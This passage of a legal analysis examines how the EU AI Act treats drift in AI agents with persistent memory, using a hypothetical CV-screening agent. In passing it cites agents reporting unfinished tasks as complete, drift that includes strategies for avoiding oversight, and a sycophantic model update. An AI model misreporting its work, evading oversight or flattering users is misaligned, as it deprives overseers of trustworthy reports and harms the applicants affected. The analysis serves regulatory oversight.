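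Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the older systems never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so their providers had no document in which to set out the changes they foresaw. This could mean that every design change affecting compliance or purpose counts as significant, however carefully the provider planned it. Alternatively, authorities might accept the provider's own earlier plans as a substitute. The amended article does not specify which reading is correct.

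The rule gives providers an incentive to leave an old design alone, even when a redesign would make the system safer. Providers of agents may be less able to do this than providers of other software. If the company that supplies the screening agent's model withdraws it in 2029, the provider will have to switch to another. The switch could well be a significant change in design, in which case the agent would need its first conformity assessment.

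### The promised guidelines

The Commission has committed to clarifying much of this. Its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies in the supply chain share responsibilities. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a news item on a Commission website, reported that the AI Office was drafting guidance to publish that year.

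The main guidance to appear since then is the Commission's May 2026 draft. It covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties themselves is to follow, as *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* explains (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published them.

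CERRE would like them to include lists of changes that do and do not count, with worked examples that both engineers and lawyers can use. It wants routine updates to be generally excluded from the test, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. Companies that constantly update AI systems would benefit from this. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for the paper's contents. The argument has some merit, because a provider that fears a new assessment may delay correcting a known fault. But a broad exemption would also have covered the change to Claude Code that was meant only to save costs and caused the agent to lose its earlier reasoning.

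## Does unplanned drift count as a substantial modification?

The AI Act doesn't settle whether a change that nobody made can be a substantial modification. No authority has yet had to decide, because the high-risk duties have not begun. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office itself describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". There are three plausible readings of the definition:

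- **Act reading:** a change needs someone's act, so drift never counts.
- **Any-cause reading:** any lasting change to the system counts if it affects compliance or the intended purpose, unless the provider settled that particular change in advance.
- **Limits reading:** the cause doesn't matter here either, but adaptation is exempt if it stays within limits that the provider foresaw and assessed. Anything beyond them can count.

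Suppose the screening agent's own notes have raised its rate of wrongful rejections from 2% to 3%. The provider would not have to do a new assessment under the act reading, but probably would under the any-cause reading. Under the limits reading, it depends on what the provider wrote in its original assessment.

### The case for requiring an act

In ordinary speech, a modification is something a person does. Article 25 fits this usage, since a customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider. The Blue Guide likewise gives the manufacturer's duties to whoever carried out the modification, but with drift there is no such person. Nannini and colleagues add that the guide's test for software was designed for separate updates and patches, where someone supplies the product again after the change. That does not happen when a deployed agent starts to behave differently.

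The any-cause reading also raises practical problems. A provider knows the day it released an update, but when an agent's notes grow a little every day, no particular date marks when they begin to raise doubts about compliance. The provider could have to carry out an assessment before it had any evidence of a problem. It might also have to carry out many, because if 200 employers use the agent, their 200 copies hold different notes and may drift in different directions.

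Under the act reading, the provider would still have to monitor a drifting agent and correct problems, but identical systems could face different duties. If an engineer typed notes into one screening agent after release and an identical agent wrote the same notes itself, both would make the same decisions, yet only the first could need a new assessment. A provider could then avoid assessments by automating changes that its staff would otherwise make by hand.

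The definition covers only changes after release. It therefore doesn't cover the provider's act of giving the agent a memory before release, though someone defending the act reading might point to that act in reply.

### The case for counting changes of any cause

Article 3(23) refers to a "change" without specifying who makes it. It exempts changes that the provider has "foreseen or planned", and people usually use "foreseen" for events rather than for their own actions. Recital 128 refers to a change that "occurs". Recital 12, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, describes self-learning as "allowing the system to change while in use".

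The exemption for systems that continue to learn is harder to reconcile with the act reading. Article 43(4) exempts changes to such systems if the provider determined them in advance, and Recital 128 confirms that these include automatic changes. If automatic changes could never be substantial modifications, they would need no exemption. The legislators may have added it only for reassurance, but courts tend to avoid interpretations that make a provision redundant.

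Two technical provisions also suggest that unplanned changes can count. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider hardly needs the agent's logs to learn about its own updates, although they could reveal a customer's changes. Where a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider must report relevant changes it discovers as well as those it intends to make.

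Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly argue that, in deciding whether a change in behaviour makes a general-purpose model new, it should not matter whether the developer altered the model or it learned while in use. This is a recommendation about models, not an interpretation of Article 3(23), but the same reasoning applies to AI systems because the people they affect face the same risk either way.

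Even under the any-cause reading, the change must be "to an AI system". If the employer starts recruiting abroad and the error rate rises because more applicants have unusual CVs, the agent itself has not changed. A rise caused entirely by new applicants therefore seems to fall outside all three readings. Article 43(4) does mention changes to a system "and its performance", which could suggest that worse results are themselves a change, but it lists performance separately from the system, and the definition in Article 3(23) mentions only the system.

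### What it takes to foresee drift

The any-cause and limits readings differ mostly in how precisely they require the provider to foresee a change. Anyone who builds an agent with persistent memory can foresee that it will store notes. If that were enough, a provider could exempt every consequence of those notes with one sentence in the technical documentation. But if the provider had to foresee each note, it could never use the exemption.

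CERRE's position is close to the limits reading, since it would exempt learning from users only within the bounds of the original risk assessment. It also takes a rule of thumb from the Blue Guide: a change is substantial if it calls for new safeguards, for instance because it makes the product riskier.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on quality management lets a provider treat changes that result from learning as planned maintenance if it has documented the changes and the expected performance in advance. They leave open whether this procedure works for gradual drift. A provider may be able to set limits on an agent's behaviour without being able to predict how it will change within them, and the Commission has not said whether such drift is "foreseen".

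In principle, a provider could calculate the bounds before release by working out how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon. With deep learning, the method behind language models, nobody can in general guarantee how new data will change a model before seeing the data.

If the exemption required such a guarantee, almost no system built on a language model could qualify for it while continuing to learn. This counts against the any-cause reading, which would require even more foresight than a calculated bound.

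A provider can promise something more modest, which is to detect and reverse drift beyond a stated limit. For example, it could test a copy of the screening agent with its current notes on 1,400 CVs every month, and restore the earlier notes if the agent wrongly rejected more than 2.5% of them. If the true rate had risen to 3%, one such test would have about an 85% chance of catching it. If the rate were still 2%, the test would have about an 8% chance of raising a false alarm. (Both figures assume that the CVs are all from qualified applicants and behave like a random sample of them.)

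This procedure limits how long excessive drift is likely to last but cannot rule it out, and it covers only the behaviour that the test measures. An authority that accepted the procedure as foresight would be accepting control in place of prediction. That seems a reasonable reading of an exemption meant for systems whose future behaviour nobody knows exactly.

Limits on memory would make the promise more credible. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants agents' memory separated by user and purpose and kept only for strictly limited periods. An agent that may keep only notes on foreign degrees, and only for three months, has fewer ways to drift than one that may record anything indefinitely.

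### Is memory part of the system?

Most drift could fall outside the definition if Pacchiardi and colleagues are right that a chatbot's memory of facts about its user changes only the model's input, not the model. They argue that a model adapts only if the data it receives modifies the model. They disagree with a suggestion, which they attribute to the European Law Institute, that a chatbot may count as adaptive merely because it adjusts its answers during a conversation.

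This distinction is sensible for models. But substantial modification concerns AI systems, and the study concedes in a footnote that memory may count as adapting the system. That concession matters more here than the main argument because the screening agent's provider sells a model together with a scaffold that includes the memory.

An assessment that ignored the agent's notes would miss part of what determines its behaviour. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that the content of an agent's notes can make it less safe even when its parameters stay the same. A provider could still argue that the notes are ordinary input, like the CVs, because both reach the model as text. However, the agent writes the notes itself and they can affect thousands of decisions, whereas a CV comes from outside and normally affects only one.

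It is less clear whether an agent that only collects notes "continues to learn" under Article 43(4). If learning requires new parameters, the provider cannot use the detailed exemption for learning systems, though it can still rely on the general exemption for foreseen changes. Article 15 supports a broader meaning because it requires providers of learning systems to control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This is a fair description of an agent that reads its own notes.

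### The argument that untraceable drift is unlawful

Nannini and colleagues offer the most developed legal analysis of drift in agents. They divide the ways an agent can change while running into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Their legal view |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | Choosing among documented tools, learning within a session, looking up documents | Not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed it |
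| Continuous learning | Updating the model's parameters or fine-tuning it on users' data | A candidate for substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it |
| Emergent drift | New ways of using tools, memory that shifts behaviour across sessions, tasks beyond the documented uses, strategies for avoiding oversight | The hardest case, with no general answer |

The paper explains the first class partly by the fact that these behaviours don't change the model's parameters or the system's architecture. But persistent memory doesn't change the parameters either, and the paper puts it under emergent drift. The real difference between the classes is how well the provider prepared. A provider that tested its agent with many sets of notes and set limits on them could plausibly move the agent's memory from emergent drift to anticipated adaptation.

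A "candidate" counts as a substantial modification only if it also affects the agent's compliance or intended purpose. An agent that learns its users' preferred date format, for example, does not need a new assessment even if nobody foresaw the change, because the change affects neither.

The paper then argues from emergent drift to a ban on some agents:

1. A provider must be able to show that its system stays within the behaviour covered by the conformity assessment.
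2. To do this, it needs records of the agent's tools, memory and rules that let it replay what happened. Otherwise it cannot tell drift from ordinary variation.
3. Without that distinction, it cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred, which becomes "unmeasurable by design".
4. Such a provider fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and post-market monitoring.
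5. A high-risk agent with untraceable drift therefore cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

This argument does not depend on drift being a substantial modification. The provider is at fault because it cannot notice drift, and an assessor can check for that inability before any drift occurs. Even someone who favours the act reading could therefore accept the conclusion.

The opening premise has good support in the Act. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so passing a test on the day of release is not enough. But the claim about replay goes too far. A provider with no record of the agent's notes can still detect large changes in whatever it measures, and by checking enough decisions it can discover that wrongful rejections have risen from 2% to 3%. Without the old notes, however, it may be unable to explain or reverse such changes.

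The paper also cites *Agent Drift* as an empirical study showing that drift is measurable. Because that study simulated its workflows, it shows how an index might work but not that providers can measure drift in their own products.

The argument is most convincing for logging, because Article 12 expressly connects logs with identifying substantial modifications. Nannini and colleagues say that none of the common agent frameworks they name (LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen) produces records that meet this standard. They also warn against relying on an agent's own account of its actions, because researchers have observed agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. The scaffold therefore has to record what happened independently of the agent.

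The effect on human oversight depends on the product. A recruiter who reviews every decision can correct mistakes even if nobody has traced the drift. But a recruiter who sees only the applications that the screening agent passes on will never notice a wrongful rejection, so oversight of that agent relies on records and samples. Post-market monitoring is a separate duty under Article 72, not one of the Chapter III, Section 2 requirements that the definition of substantial modification refers to. A provider that neglects it breaks the law, but that breach is not by itself a substantial modification.

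The conclusion is also stricter than another part of the same paper. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with k tools can follow up to kⁿ sequences of tools over n steps. Ten tools and six steps give a million sequences, too many to test one by one. They say that defining the range of acceptable behaviour and keeping an agent within it is an unsolved engineering problem. Yet they say a provider need not solve such problems before release, only address them to the degree the Act requires.

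That second statement seems closer to the law, since Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, not complete knowledge. The paper could more safely conclude that a provider that gives a high-risk agent lasting memory but keeps no usable record of how the memory changes will probably fail the logging requirement. A provider that regularly saves copies of the memory, compares behaviour with the baseline and has a procedure for reviewing deviations may comply even if it cannot trace every change. The paper recommends similar measures as a minimum.

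### "The current legal position"

Nannini and colleagues describe their conclusion as "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". Adam Leon Smith, a co-author, repeats the point in a short version for providers. That description was premature even when the paper came out in April 2026. The requirements were part of an adopted law, but according to the paper, the high-risk obligations would begin in August 2026, and the requirements bind systems marketed after the applicable dates.

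The European Union has since postponed those obligations, so in December 2026 the AI Act's high-risk rules do not stop a provider from selling a screening agent whose drift it cannot trace, although other laws may. The argument still holds, but it will start to matter later. A provider planning a product for 2028 should take it seriously now, because the provider cannot recreate logs it never kept.

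### Linked hospital systems

An agent can also perform worse because of someone else's update. In the hospital example from CERRE, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and its vendor recalibrates it as planned. Three other vendors' systems depend on that score directly or indirectly:

- The anaesthesia system suggests more cautious doses for high-risk patients.
- The ward alarm uses tighter thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff do not face constant false alarms.
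- The bed management system uses the ward alarm's estimates to help decide when patients can go home.

Suppose the alarm treats any patient who scores above 10% as high risk and uses a looser threshold for everyone else. An 80-year-old patient used to score 12% and now scores 8%. The new score may be more accurate, but the alarm's vendor chose the looser threshold for the kind of patient who used to score 8%. The alarm might now go off later for this patient, and the bed management system might suggest an earlier discharge.

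Under the act reading, the only modification was the vendor's planned change to the scoring system. The any-cause reading probably gives the same result, because only the alarm's input changed and its software stayed the same. All four systems could therefore keep their assessments even though the patient had become less safe.

CERRE points out that the risk profile of the combined systems may change even if none of them has undergone a substantial modification. An authority could treat the whole chain as one system, but it would then have to decide who its provider is. The hospital connected the parts but may know little about how each works. The vendors have that knowledge, but they may not know what the hospital has connected their parts to.

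The alarm's vendor could reduce the problem by stating in its documentation which version of the scoring system it tested with. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so the hospital would know that the new scores fall outside what the vendor assessed. This only helps if someone tells the hospital about the update.

Agents that find their own tools make such chains harder to document. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent may connect to an outside service that nobody knew about when the system was assessed. The Act calls for written agreements between suppliers and providers, but a provider cannot have one with a service that its agent discovers at runtime. The new tool arguably changes the system itself. The any-cause reading could cover this, and so could the limits reading if the provider had assessed only a fixed list of tools. On the act reading, the agent's choice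 of tool would not count.

### Agents that enter a high-risk use by themselves

Drift could also affect what an agent is for. The office agent that decides by itself to score job applicants is an example of a problem CERRE raises.

The definition of substantial modification doesn't cover this case on any reading. It compares a high-risk system with its initial conformity assessment, and the office agent was not high-risk and never had such an assessment. Article 25 doesn't apply either, because the provider defines the system's intended purpose, and an agent cannot change that purpose by behaving differently.

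Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agentic systems of this kind. An authority might therefore conclude that the office agent was high-risk from the start, especially if its provider advertised it for "any office task" and gave it access to applicants' files.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers who want to avoid this to exclude high-risk uses in their contracts and block them technically. They think a general disclaimer is not enough if customers can still easily use the agent for hiring. The technical block is more useful against drift than the contract term, because an agent that cannot open applicants' files cannot start ranking them.

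The outcome is different for an agent that is already high-risk. Suppose the screening agent has access to staff records and starts recommending employees for promotion. The provider's stated purpose is still recruitment, so it is doubtful whether the intended purpose has changed. But the provider's accuracy figures and oversight measures do not cover promotions, so compliance is in question. If a change can qualify without a person making it, this is probably a substantial modification because it affects compliance.

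### The screening agent under each reading

The table applies the three readings to a lasting rise in wrongful rejections from 2% to 3%. It assumes that the high-risk rules apply and that the provider documented an error rate of 2%, except where the table gives a higher assessed limit. A rise above the documented figure casts doubt on compliance.

| Cause of the rise | Act reading | Any-cause reading | Limits reading |
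|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes, with an assessed limit of 2.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's notes, with an assessed limit of 4% | No | Probably | No |
| More applicants with unusual CVs | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A lasting fault on the model supplier's servers | Arguable | Yes | Yes, unless the provider foresaw and assessed it |
| An engineer's unplanned rewrite of the instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

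Under the act reading, it is arguable whether the server fault counts as a substantial modification, because the supplier's engineers did act, but on their own servers and without intending to alter the agent. In the case with the 4% limit, the rise could still be exempt under the any-cause reading if the provider had determined these particular changes in advance. That is unlikely, because the agent wrote the notes later.

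The limits reading seems the best of the three. It explains why the Act exempts automatic changes only under conditions, and it gives providers an exemption they can use. Its weakness is that providers propose their own limits, so a provider could document an error rate of "up to 10%" and exempt almost any drift. But the provider would have to show that an agent with a 10% error rate still met the accuracy requirement, and customers would see the figure too. The Commission could strengthen this reading by stating in its guidelines how narrow the limits must be.

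### What the label changes

If the drift is a substantial modification, the new assessment covers every requirement, so it might reveal that the increase to 3% reflects a more serious problem, such as a sharp rise in errors for applicants over fifty. Otherwise, the provider investigates what its monitoring has detected and may stop once the overall rate returns to 2%.

Classifying drift in a screening agent as a substantial modification does not require an independent assessment, because the provider assesses its own product. The classification would matter more for a medical device, where a notified body may have to review the change.

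The provider may be able to avoid a new assessment by undoing the drift. If it restores the agent's notes from the day of the original assessment, and tests show that the agent behaves as it did then, there is little reason to treat the agent as a new system. Whether drift counts as a substantial modification therefore matters most when the provider can't or doesn't want to undo it. A model that has trained itself may be impossible to restore if nobody kept a copy of the earlier version. A provider may also want to keep notes that have made the agent better for most applicants but worse for a few.

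The label could also change who is responsible. If recruiters deliberately teach the agent to reject people with career gaps, the employer has arguably made a substantial modification and become the provider. According to the law firm Steptoe, the original provider would then have to help the employer with the new assessment. If the agent picks up the same habit from ordinary use, it is hard to say that the employer made the change, so the original provider should remain responsible.

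Even if a change from any cause can count as a substantial modification, that may make no difference for agents already on sale before December 2027. They are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and the European Union's Digital Omnibus does not define a significant change. A design is something that people choose, so an agent that fills its memory as its designers intended still has the same design.

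## What must EU providers and deployers do while a system is in use?

A provider must keep a high-risk system compliant for as long as people use it, even if no change requires a new conformity assessment. The deployer has fewer duties, but the provider depends on the deployer for much of its information. Both sets of duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the screening agent, and the exemption for older systems applies to both.

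### The provider's continuing duties

Article 9 of the AI Act describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life. Before release, the provider identifies the foreseeable risks, takes measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, it must also evaluate any other risks that appear in its monitoring data. If the screening agent's notes start to influence whom it rejects, the provider must add that risk to its file and consider how to reduce it.

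The Act doesn't set how often a provider must repeat its tests. Article 9 requires testing before release but sets no other firm deadline. Article 17 requires a quality management system (written procedures for staying compliant), which must specify the tests the provider will run before, during and after development, and how often. The provider therefore chooses the interval, but an authority could object to yearly tests of an agent that writes new notes every day, because Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

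Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse enough data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements, so it cannot just wait for complaints. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. In the hospital example, the vendor of the ward alarm would have to watch for the effects of the recalibrated risk scores, even though nobody had modified the alarm.

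The provider describes its monitoring in a plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt binding rules on the plan's contents by February 2026. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke consolidated, guidance and a template replace those rules. Providers will therefore have more freedom but less certainty about what an authority will accept.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate biased feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. This rule may cover agents that only keep notes. Suppose the screening agent records that recruiters rarely interview people with career gaps, and starts forwarding fewer of these applicants. Recruiters then interview even fewer, which seems to confirm the note. The provider could forbid notes about recruiters' choices. It could also have the agent forward a few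 randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject, so that the agent receives some evidence against its notes.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection or other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for detecting slow drift, since a single employer may need about 17 months of checked cases to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which supports keeping the logs longer, although they contain applicants' personal data. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the original test reports should still be available even if the logs have been deleted.

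### The deployer's continuing duties

Under Article 26, the employer must use the agent according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the employer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. This last duty could matter when the employer starts recruiting abroad, because the agent may then receive applications unlike those in the provider's tests.

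The employer monitors the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the instructions largely determine what the employer looks for. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the agent's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it, any predetermined changes and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

Even a diligent employer could hardly detect a rise from 2% to 3% on its own. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a year, 1,000 of them from qualified people, and the agent correctly rejects the other 9,000. Then 20 of the agent's 9,020 rejections are wrong at the old rate, and 30 of 9,030 at the new one. A recruiter who rereads 200 randomly chosen rejections every month would find about five wrongful ones a year at the old rate and eight at the new one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

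The provider can detect drift more easily if it can combine results from many customers. If the same fault affected 200 such employers, as a problem with the underlying model might, the wrongful rejections in their combined monthly samples would rise from about 89 at the old rate to 133 at the new one, which would be a clear warning. But if only one employer's notes caused the drift, the combined monthly count would rise by only about 0.2. To find that kind of drift, the provider has to test each employer's copy separately, for instance by running its standard test CVs with that employer's current notes.

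### From the employer's log to the provider's decision

Some signs of drift are visible without anyone checking the agent's decisions. Suppose the screening agent normally searches a database for the local equivalent of a foreign degree. When it was assessed, it skipped this search for 5% of applicants with foreign degrees. By spring 2028, one employer's log shows that it skips the search for 30% of them.

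1. **The employer notices.** If the instructions tell it to report a figure above 10%, it should see the problem. If they don't mention skipped searches, it may never look.
2. **The employer informs the provider.** If it has reason to think the agent presents an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also inform the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend the agent.
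3. **The provider looks for the cause.** It runs its test CVs with the original notes and again with the employer's current notes. Wrongful rejections rise from 2% to 3%. The whole increase falls on applicants with foreign degrees, who make up a tenth of the qualified applicants and whose rate has gone from 11% to 21%. One of the agent's notes says that the degree search rarely changes the result.
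4. **The provider decides whether the agent still complies.** Its documented accuracy for this group is now badly wrong, which gives it reason to think that the agent does not comply. Under Article 20, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, whereas a recall takes copies already in use out of service.
5. **The provider informs others.** It must tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers about the non-compliance. If the agent presents a risk in the sense of step 2, the provider must also investigate the causes with the employer and inform the authority.

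Restoring the original notes and blocking new ones about the degree search would probably be enough in this case. The provider should also check the other 199 employers' agents, which could have written similar notes, then add the risk to its risk-management file and decide whether the change was a substantial modification.

Article 20 is about the system and doesn't expressly require anyone to reconsider applicants the system has already rejected. The employer could use its logs to find applicants whose degrees the agent did not look up, then review their applications again. Whether it must do so depends on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules.

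### Serious incidents

The provider may also have to report a serious incident under Article 73. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the category most relevant to recruitment. If the agent wrongly rejects many more people with foreign degrees, this could be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. A rise of one percentage point in wrongful rejections, spread evenly across all applicants, would be much less likely to count as a serious incident.

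The provider must report immediately once it has established that the agent caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The Act also sets outer limits:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. With gradual drift, that date can be hard to determine. In the example, it could be the day the employer saw the skipped searches or the day the provider's tests linked them to wrongful rejections. The later date seems more natural, because skipping a search is not itself a serious incident. A provider that is still unsure of the details can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

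While investigating a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Clearing the agent's notes, the easiest repair, would be such an alteration because it can destroy evidence. The provider can still act quickly by having the employer suspend the agent, saving a copy of the notes and logs, informing the authority, and then restoring the old notes.

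### Where information gets lost

The first weak point is that neither Article 72 nor Article 26 expressly gives the provider a right to the employer's logs or the agent's notes. Under Article 72, deployers "may" supply monitoring data, and under Article 26 they must inform the provider "where relevant". If the logs and notes are on the employer's own servers, the provider needs a contract that lets it see them or run tests on them there.

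Information from the model's supplier is often harder to get. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), from the same industry-supported series as CERRE's paper on changing systems, points out that a provider using a model through an online interface typically cannot see the supplier's logs. The duty to keep logs does not solve this, because it covers only logs under the provider's control. If a fault on the supplier's servers makes the screening agent worse, the provider's own records may show the bad answers but not the cause.

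The Act also places no separate duty on suppliers to help investigate a serious incident. Schnurr explains that they must help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. Under that provision, the provider and its suppliers agree in writing on information and access. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The amended Article 25(4) expressly lists AI models among the supplies it covers.

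Schnurr recommends that, under the agreements, suppliers announce updates and newly discovered faults without waiting for a request, since a provider cannot ask about a fault it doesn't know exists. Providers should also be able to ask suppliers questions when investigating a problem of their own. If an answer could reveal trade secrets, a trusted third party might check the supplier's data and report only the conclusion.

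Many providers access a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its developer. CERRE (2025) warned that the Act barely addresses these intermediaries, although they could be central to monitoring risks. Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts and limiting the duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that deal directly with the provider of the high-risk system. This is practical, because a provider often cannot identify every company further up the chain. But each extra company in the chain can delay or distort the information, and a provider with 15 days to report an incident may spend much of that time waiting for a reply.

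Schnurr's proposal would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Without this exception, suppliers could sell models for recruitment while disclaiming any duty to help.

Providers that use the same model may also fail to learn from each other. A fault that affects one in a thousand requests might look like ordinary variation to each provider, but the model's supplier could see a pattern across all their complaints. Schnurr suggests that suppliers tell providers about incidents in other systems built on the same model, and that the industry set up a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

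### Updating the fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out their own fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council using the screening agent would need an assessment, but an ordinary retailer using the same agent would not.

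The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. If the deployer considers any of this to have changed or to be out of date, it must update the information. In the example, the city council would have to add the higher risk for applicants with foreign degrees.

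This duty is a weak form of re-evaluation, because the deployer has to update the written assessment but does not have to test the agent again. The duty also depends on what the deployer "considers" to have changed, so a council that never hears about the skipped searches has no reason to update it. Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the authority of the assessment's results, but doesn't expressly require a new notice after each update.

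The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office prepared it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the assessment relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

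Under the amended Act, deployers can refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment instead of writing them again. This saves work, but if that assessment is old, the new document could include outdated information.

### What the draft standards add

Following the European standards for these duties is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to document how it will meet the requirements by other means. Nannini and colleagues describe the main drafts as they stood in early 2026:

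| Draft standard | Subject | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Public consultation complete |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Confidential working draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Confidential working draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Confidential working draft |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Draft supporting standard |

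According to the European Parliament's research service, the quality management standard was the only one of these that the standards bodies had published by October 2026. It is relevant to drift because it has a rule on planned maintenance and because the Act makes post-market monitoring part of quality management.

The risk management draft requires a provider to consider a system's autonomy and how it adapts during operation when identifying what makes it risky. The screening agent's note-taking should therefore appear in the risk file from the beginning. The contents of the draft on logging and oversight are less certain. Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act itself what that draft must address, such as how people can oversee an agent that takes many steps without asking for approval. Providers cannot yet assume that the final text will specify whether they must log each change to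 an agent's memory.

The standards bodies aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026, and can publish six of the most delayed ones directly after a positive vote at the consultation stage. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

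The finished standards may still not cover agents adequately. A report by the think tank The Future Society, cited by Nannini and colleagues, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Other official advice is at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society, discussed agents on 16 November only as a possible topic for future work.

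### Does corrective action make a new assessment less important?

Once a provider knows that its system is non-compliant, it generally makes little difference whether drift counts as a substantial modification. Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately to correct the system, whatever caused the problem. Authorities can also demand proof that a system complies, along with any logs the provider controls, without first deciding whether someone has modified it.

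Article 20 may not apply when the provider has doubts but no evidence of a breach, and so no particular reason to think the agent breaks the rules. For example, the log might show that the screening agent now uses its tools very differently, while its overall error rate is still 2%. If that drift counts as a substantial modification, though, the provider still has to check every requirement again.

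When the error rate reaches 3%, the provider could also leave the agent unchanged and update the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires in the instructions. The instructions would then be accurate, but the Act also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. If the provider revised the figure after every small rise in errors, the agent's performance could drift far from what was originally assessed while the instructions remained correct. A new conformity assessment would at least force the provider to justify the higher rate.

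Corrective action also depends on someone looking for problems, because a provider that seldom tests its agent will seldom have reason to consider it non-compliant. The provider would probably be breaching its monitoring duty, but an authority would have to discover the breach. A new assessment triggered by drift has the same weakness, because the provider must first notice the drift. But after a planned update, the provider already knows that something has changed and can test the agent before any harm appears in the logs.

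## When must a general-purpose model be evaluated again?

A change to the model inside the screening agent can make the agent worse. The AI Act has separate rules for the model, which already apply, unlike the high-risk rules for the agent. The substantial-modification test does not work for a general-purpose model because it compares a changed system with its initial conformity assessment and its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no conformity assessment and no single purpose, since one company may use it to read CVs and another to write software.

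The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models continuing duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. Providers must keep technical documentation, including their test results, up to date, although some open-source models are exempt. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Systemic risks are dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market, such as help with large cyberattacks.

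The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training, including any later training, has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 3 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess the model's systemic risks. If the total had stayed below 10²⁵, the provider would have had to update its documentation. None of these duties expressly requires the provider to repeat its tests.

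### One model for its whole life

In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which builds its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, so the provider's own changes do not create a new model. On this view, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was part of GPT-4o's lifecycle.

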